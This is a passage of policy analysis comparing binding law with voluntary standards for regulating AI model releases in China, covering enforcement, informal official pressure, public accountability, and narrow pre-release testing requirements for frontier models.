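Law's clearest advantage over standards is enforcement, because officials can use a binding rule to order a delay, demand test results or fine a company. This power is much less useful if inspectors can't tell a dangerous model from a safe one, and a precise standard helps them do so. A precise standard could also help a court decide whether a developer was at fault.

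Webster adds that the Chinese government can use legal or other means to stop a company from releasing model weights. A call from an official may be enough. Such pressure is quick and can deal with dangers that existing rules don't cover, but the public may never learn that it happened or why. Companies cannot plan for it, and researchers cannot check whether officials were worried about a weapon, a political embarrassment or a lost export.

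A published law would make those decisions more visible but would increase public accountability only modestly. TC260, MOFCOM and the legislature all invite comments on drafts. MOFCOM also consulted major companies before it published the October proposal, so large developers had early input in either system. Chinese voters cannot remove the leaders who make the final choice. The practical benefit of a law is a fixed text that companies and injured people could cite in court and outsiders could compare with what officials do.

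The case for binding law is strongest when a release cannot be reversed. If 20 developers follow a voluntary standard but another publishes a model that helps people make biological weapons, neither the compliance of the 20 nor later fines and lawsuits can recall it. The state needs the power to require tests, and to stop the release if necessary, while the developer still holds the only copies.

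Supporters of standards can reply that the same irreversibility makes a mistaken ban harmful. Defenders may need an open model that a bad test classifies as dangerous, and a Chinese ban would not stop a foreign developer from publishing something similar. This is a good reason to keep the binding rules narrow. A law could require pre-release tests only for models near the frontier, let a standard define those tests, and give officials a short period in which to object. Recommended standards can reasonably play a larger role for agents that a company runs on its own servers, because the company can correct most mistakes the next day.
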